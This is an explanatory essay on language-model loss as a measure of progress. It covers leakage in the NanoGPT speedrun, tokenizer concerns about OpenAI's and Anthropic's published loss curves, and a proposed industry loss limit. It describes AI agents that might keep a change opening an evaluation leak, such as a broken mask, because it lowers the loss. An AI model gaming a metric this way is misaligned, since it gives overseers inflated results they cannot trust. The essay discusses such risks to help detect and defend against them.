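In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the training loss correctly indicated that a larger token pool helped, but gave a poor estimate of how much. Enlarging the pool from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered the training loss by 0.030 nats and the causal loss by 0.065. A developer using the training loss to decide whether the larger pool justified coordinating more processors would have seen less than half of the improvement.

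### Contests scored on loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible. Entrants use the same eight-processor hardware and the same corpus of web text. Contests like this can also influence how large models are trained. For example, developers later used the Muon optimiser, one of the speedrun's best-known contributions, to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

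In a speedrun, a model with a leak would reach the target loss sooner. Sun and colleagues' conversion gives a rough idea of how much sooner. If a drop of 0.067 nats is equivalent to training on 1.6 times as many tokens, and the effect scales smoothly, a leak of 0.035 nats is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as many. That would cut training time by more than a fifth without making the model any better at writing. The speedrun's models and data differ from those Sun and colleagues used, so the exact figure could be well off.

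A fixed validation set also risks data leakage, since an entrant could train on the text or close copies of it. The rules need particular care if the model may keep learning while it is being scored. This can be legitimate if the software scores each token before the model trains on it, as in the prequential coding that Greene describes. But if the model can train on a passage before being scored on it, or the entrant can report the loss from a second pass through the validation text, the loss can fall towards zero through memorisation.

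Even people with no wish to cheat will tend to find leaks, because they keep whatever lowers the loss. Suppose someone tries 200 leak-free changes whose true effects on the loss are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The best of them will typically lower the loss by about 0.027 nats. If one further change does nothing except open a leak that lowers the loss by 0.035 nats, it will beat all 200 about 95% of the time.

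AI agents make this problem more pressing because they can try many changes. By April 2026, agents had been credited with four of the speedrun's recent records. An agent that sees only the loss has no reason to prefer a better optimiser to a broken mask if both lower the loss equally. One precaution would be to run a perturbation test on every candidate before counting its loss, since the test takes far less time than the training run.

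Agents' records can also be contaminated in another way, because the idea behind a record may already have been in the agent's own training data, through public code or a published paper. The lower loss is then genuine but weaker evidence that the agent can do original research. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often an agent's ideas work.

### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

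In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for a series of base models, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's curve. These are comparisons between whole generations of models, which differ in architecture, data and computing power.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, date the start of the steeper fall in log-perplexity to February 2026. Because the data cover only 13 models, the estimated acceleration depends a good deal on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that METR puts the new rate at four to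 ten times the earlier one.

OpenAI scored all the models on one fixed set of held-out code, which removes some of the problems with ordinary training curves. Developers change their data mixture from one generation to the next, so training losses from 2022 and 2026 are measured on different text. A fixed set avoids this, and if it stays out of the training data, models also can't lower their scores by memorising it.

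OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That increase would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore make progress before 2026 look too slow and the later acceleration look too large. It could not produce the steep fall itself if the recent models share a tokenizer.

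Mowshowitz notes that the held-out set is also small. This affects the curve's level more than its shape, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually easy sample would lower the loss for all of them.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation for the steeper fall. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied the research it had accumulated and had spare computing power to use. The timing fits, since a model known as Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that pretraining loss barely changed between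 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which is consistent with gw's explanation.

If this is right, the steep part of the curve is partly catch-up, and extrapolating it for several years would be a mistake even though the improvement is real.

Loss has fallen faster, but two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no similar acceleration. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance when reasoning through a problem before answering. Progress of that kind raises benchmark scores without lowering the base model's loss, so capabilities could have grown steadily while the source of the growth changed.

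For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal but hardly moved the loss. A smooth capability index is therefore weak evidence against the loss figures.

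Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the contrast comes from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so the two loss levels aren't directly comparable.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set a common limit as well as to describe progress. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would commit not to pass the limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica describes two problems that Anthropic raised. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the wait finding better ways to train. In both cases, a company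 could respect the limit, report its loss honestly and still build a much more capable model.

The measurement would have to be very precise. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, a range of only 0.02. A tokenizer that split the code into 3% fewer tokens would shift a loss of 0.70 by about that much.

A limit would also reverse the usual incentive. A researcher promoting a new architecture benefits if the reported loss is too low, but a company close to a limit would benefit if it were too high. Leakage would hurt that company by lowering its reported loss, so an auditor would have to look for errors that raise the loss, such as evaluating the model on a text format it has rarely seen.
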